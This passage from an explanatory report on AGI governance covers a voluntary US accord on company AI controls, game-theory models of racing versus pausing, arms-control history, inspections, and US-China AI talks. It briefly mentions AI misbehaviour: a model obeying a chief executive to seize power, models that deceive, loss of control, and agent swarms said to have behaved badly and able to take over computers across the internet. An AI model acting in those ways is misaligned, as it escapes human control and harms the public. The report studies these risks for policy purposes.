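- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the same principles.

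The commitments became more definite on 3 December, when the companies met administration officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor on time.

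Even with full compliance, most of the danger of a coup would remain, because the accord mainly concerns models that are dangerous or disobedient. A model that obeyed a chief executive's orders to help him seize power would not have malfunctioned. The board committees could try to stop him, but they may fail. OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he was back as chief executive within days. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

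The accord offers even less protection against a president. Its four commitments bind companies but do not restrict what the White House or the armed forces may do with the companies' models. Four members of Trump's administration, including the director of national intelligence and a senior Pentagon official, lead the new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI.

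## Can rivals agree to slow down, and what else could they do?

Premise 2 is that someone will build AGI whatever any one country or company does. If that is true, a government that holds back only lets a rival build it first. But people have sometimes chosen not to develop a powerful technology, or have developed it more slowly than they could have. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, calls AGI "far from inevitable" and points to existing limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans.

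### When restraint has worked and when it has failed

| Technology | What happened | Gain from breaking the rule alone | Could others see a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and have eliminated about 99% | Slightly cheaper refrigerators and foam | Yes, by testing the air |
| Gene-edited babies | A Chinese scientist announced the first in 2018, and a Chinese court jailed him | Little | Usually |
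| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, though President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 might by the 1970s | Large | Often, because the plants are big |
| Battleships | A 1922 treaty limited them until Japan left at the end of 1936 | Large | Yes |
| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union signed a ban in 1972 and secretly expanded its program | Large, in Soviet eyes | No, because the treaty had no inspections |
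| Poison gas | Governments renounced gas shells in 1899, and Germany released gas from cylinders in 1915 | A hope of breaking the deadlock in the trenches | Only once an army used it |

Restraint held best where a violator would gain little power and other countries could catch it. In 2018 scientists found that a banned ozone-depleting chemical was declining more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and those emissions soon fell.

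AGI looks more like the bomb or the battleship, since a government that accepts premise 3 expects to gain a great deal by building it alone. Dozens of countries that could have built a nuclear bomb chose not to, often because an ally protected them, which is encouraging about countries that are behind in a race. The record of the leaders is discouraging, since none of the five original nuclear powers has given up its weapons. The naval treaty suggests that inspections may not be enough to preserve an agreement. Nobody can hide a battleship, yet the treaty ended because Japan's leaders wanted a bigger navy and openly gave notice that they were leaving.

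Commercial demand makes AGI harder to restrain than anything in the table. Fossil fuels are a closer comparison in this respect, and global carbon dioxide emissions rose by more than half in the thirty years after governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992.

Biologists have shown that a short pause is easier than a ban. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules, and the work resumed. Few laboratories could do the experiments then, and little money depended on them.

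The best reason to think governments could restrain AGI is that it needs specialized chips from a handful of companies. Aguirre proposes that governments measure the computing power developers use and cap it for both training and running models, partly through limits built into the chips. The caps would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let engineers do more with the same chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

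So premise 2 is plausible as a claim that someone will eventually build AGI, but doubtful as a claim that someone will do so within a few years even if the leaders stop. The leaders are American laboratories, and Chinese laboratories save effort by following them, so an American official who cites premise 2 is partly predicting what Americans will do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

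Even if two governments could watch each other's projects, each would need a reason to keep an agreement to slow down. People who think such an agreement is hopeless usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers to keep the agreement if the other does, and breaks it only because it expects the other to break it.

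Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing, which they set out as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The table shows what one government would get in each outcome, on an arbitrary scale for each game.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
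| Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

(The table that Katzke and Futerman print agrees with their text only if the payoff of the player who chooses the column comes first.)

In the prisoner's dilemma a government should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, because 4 is more than 3. In the trust dilemma, the right choice depends on p, the probability that the rival will hold back. The expected payoffs are

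holding back: 10p

racing: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better for the government if 9p is greater than 1, so the chance that its rival also holds back only has to be more than 1 in 9.

That low figure depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the expected payoff from racing would be 1 + 8p, and holding back would be better only if p were above 1/2. If it were 12, the expected payoff from racing would be 1 + 11p, which is always more than 10p. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better for each side however much it trusted the other.

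Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But those two payoffs are 10 and 1 in all three examples, while the trust required is 1 in 9 in one and unattainable in another. The fear of being left behind also matters. If holding back alone were worth −8 instead of 0, and racing alone stayed at 2, p would have to be above 9 in 17, or about 53%, for the government to hold back.

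They give racing alone a low value because a lone racer could still provoke a war, lose control of its system or lose its democracy to whoever ran the project. That is reasonable for a country that hurries, but a country whose rival had really stopped could build slowly and avoid some of the danger. It might then value building alone at much more than 2. The best reply is that the rival would probably notice and start again, or attack, so the country would not stay alone for long.

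Researchers at RAND have used both kinds of game. One 2026 study, summarized in a RAND newsletter, finds that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma, but might cooperate if they decided the risks of speed outweighed the benefits. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could make cooperation possible.

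### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out how bad a loss of control would have to be before a selfish government preferred to pause. Two states compete to build ASI, and four variables describe their situation:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far one state is ahead.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
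- C, the cost of uncontrolled ASI, is the harm that both states suffer if the winner loses control. A value of 2 means that this is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. When it is high, neither a lead nor extra speed does much to settle who wins.

Each state either pauses, which slows it down but removes all risk from its system, or races, which gives its system a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% partly on the 2023 survey of AI researchers and partly on an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Neither survey asked about the risk from a race, so the 15% is a judgment.

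The model has four possible outcomes. In "Preemption" both states race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to, as in the trust dilemma. In "Subversion" the leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it. The table shows which outcome the model gives for different values of C when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| Outcome | Evenly matched states | Leader has an 88% chance if both choose the same policy |
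|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched governments that both thought losing control was three times as bad as winning was good could therefore keep to a pause, provided they trusted each other. If one were clearly ahead, the same governments would end up in Subversion, because the leader would have little to gain from taking risks, while the follower would have no real hope of winning without them. This casts doubt on the expectation that American restraint alone would bring Chinese restraint.

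Pausing becomes easier if the prize (W) is smaller or the contest is less predictable (a higher σ). For evenly matched states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the minimum C for a mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8, and lowering W to 0.7 has about the same effect. If racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, the minimum C would rise to 2.9. It would rise to about 6.8 if racing still gave the same boost in speed, but in this model a smaller risk comes with a smaller boost, which makes racing less tempting.

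The model's most generous assumption is that a pause makes ASI completely safe. One of the states still wins after a mutual pause, with no chance of disaster, so the model describes a careful contest more than a permanent ban. If the extra time only partly solved the control problem, pausing would be worth less. The model also assumes that the states choose only once and cannot cheat. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

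Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see C as high. They cite the 2023 statements by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from before 2025, including President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

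### Inspections that reveal too much

A pause in the Trust range depends on each government knowing what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman adopt the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. An agreement needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but that openness may also expose military secrets, and a government may prefer an arms race to exposing them.

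This tradeoff is worse when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike, because inspectors then have to examine it closely. It is also worse when the technology is used throughout the army and the economy, because a close look then reveals a great deal. AI in general has both problems. To find out whether a data center was training a forbidden model, inspectors might need to see its code or records of what its chips were doing. They could then learn how the country's best models worked or which weapons depended on them. They could also learn how the building got its power, which would be useful to a government planning sabotage.

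Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build ASI would be easier to inspect, because it would need the largest data centers and nobody would yet depend on its product. Satellites can find such buildings without revealing anything new. Governments could also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips, and could keep their military AI in separate buildings so that inspectors would never have to go near it.

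They concede that this would become harder if engineers learned to train ASI across many small sites or with far fewer chips. Automated research adds another difficulty, because the chips that answer customers' questions during the day could run thousands of AI researchers at night. A data center might therefore help set off an intelligence explosion without looking any different from the outside.

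Imperfect inspections can still be useful. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is complying, and that inspectors would catch a cheating state 80% of the time and never wrongly accuse a compliant one. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability of compliance rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. That is above the 50% needed for holding back to be the better choice when racing alone is worth 9, but below the 91% needed when racing alone is worth 9.9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that political will is the bigger obstacle.

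### The options and their costs

Governments could use such inspections to support a complete halt or much weaker measures. The options differ in how much they would slow AI and in who would have to agree.

| Option | What it involves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Every country stops development above a set limit | Delays the benefits, rewards anyone who cheats, and needs the most inspection |
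| Slower agreed pace | Developers continue, but leave time for safety work and outside checks | Hard to define or measure, and competitors need permission to coordinate |
| Spending a lead on safety | The leader slows down by no more than its lead | Gains only months, and helps only if the follower does not speed up |
| Joint international project | Rivals pool chips and researchers under shared control | Shares secrets and concentrates power in one project |
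| Freedom of Action | The United States pays now to keep several strategies available | Expensive, and does not slow anyone by itself |

The best-known call for a moratorium is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute's polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a ban would give China an enormous advantage. This objection is strong if the ban applies only to the United States, but not if China also obeys it.

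A joint project would remove the need to inspect a rival's program, because both countries' scientists would work in the same one. The two governments would have to agree on who could give the system orders, a question at least as hard as the one over which the Baruch Plan failed in 1946. If the project went wrong, there might be no independent laboratory with the computers to correct it.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the seven strategies that RAND's researchers would keep open under Freedom of Action. In three of them, people and advanced AI learn to coexist, either under American dominance, through joint development that includes China, or with voluntary precautions and better preparation for accidents. Three others aim to prevent dangerous AI or help people survive it: a verified global moratorium, a policy of stopping at home and destroying foreign projects if necessary, and,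 if everything else fails, hardened settlements where some people could live independently. The last is to accelerate development and trust markets to make AI safe.

The choice among them depends on five uncertainties:

- how soon AI will become too dangerous to be worth building
- whether people can live stably alongside very capable AI
- whether countries can agree on restraint
- whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage
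- whether governments can suppress a program that refuses to stop

If a decisive advantage is possible and the United States can keep it, acting alone may make sense. Cooperation becomes an option if restraint is possible. Keeping every option open is sensible, but some may disappear because companies will keep improving their models while officials study the question. Clark thinks the United States is in practice following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

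Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a less familiar alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND. They want to make the systems that AI depends on more resilient, so that the United States can deter conflict over AGI without disrupting its own progress. They draw on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could survive a rival getting AGI first would be less afraid of losing and have less reason to race.

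### What waiting costs

Every option that slows AI also delays whatever good AGI would do. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the most developed argument about the harm from delay. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people who don't play can expect to go on living. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting if we consider only the interests of people alive today.

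A simplified calculation shows why. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose AGI would quickly end nearly all deaths, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. A year's delay would then allow about 60 million deaths that AGI could have prevented, or 0.75% of the people alive, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AGI would prevent one death in ten, the threshold is only 0.075 points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living, while a year's delay would do them little harm.

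The first year of extra safety work would probably reduce the risk much more than the tenth. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before putting it to full use. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Amodei reasons similarly about timing. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, advocates of racing make the related argument that slower AI progress would also slow the safety research that depends on capable models.

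But a late pause is also the hardest to keep. A country about to finish AGI would have the most to gain from breaking its promise, and its rival would have the strongest reason to attack. Governments that want a brief pause at the end would need to agree on inspections well before then.

### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. People who disagree about whether to slow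 down can agree on building those tools, which may be why so many signed.

OpenAI supported the letter. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman was shaken by his company's attack on Hugging Face and said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden".

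Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that companies must slow down now. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps, which could overlap. First, companies would let in independent evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. Then companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

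Amodei says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without ending training. That makes his plan easier to accept than a moratorium but harder to enforce, because a company could always claim that it had taken enough time. The second step also needs government help, because American competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree to delay their products, even for a good reason.

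The Trump administration has not offered that help. Trump dismissed a slowdown in September, and he and six companies later signed the voluntary accord on internal controls, which does not limit the pace of development. In November he told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

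The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

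By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the governments also hoped to share ways of testing advanced systems. Shared tests would be a small start on verification, since governments that measure danger differently will have trouble agreeing on when to stop.

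Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act by itself in major military operations. This agreement goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also doesn't limit what either country may develop. Both armies have reasons of their own not to let a machine start a war, so they give up little by making this promise, and it is weak evidence that they could keep a harder one.

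Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If both leaders fear losing control, they share the interest that makes a trust dilemma possible. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the meeting. Yet at the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and he also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". Anyone who believes that slogan puts a high value on racing while the rival holds back, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

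American policy on chips is still mostly competitive. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers, which was one of the gaps in the rules that Anthropic had complained about. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* say Beijing is prepared to respond in kind. So controls that might make a slowdown safer for the United States also make one harder to negotiate.

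Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, which makes it harder for Trump to keep his promises to Xi but may increase pressure for domestic AI rules. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.
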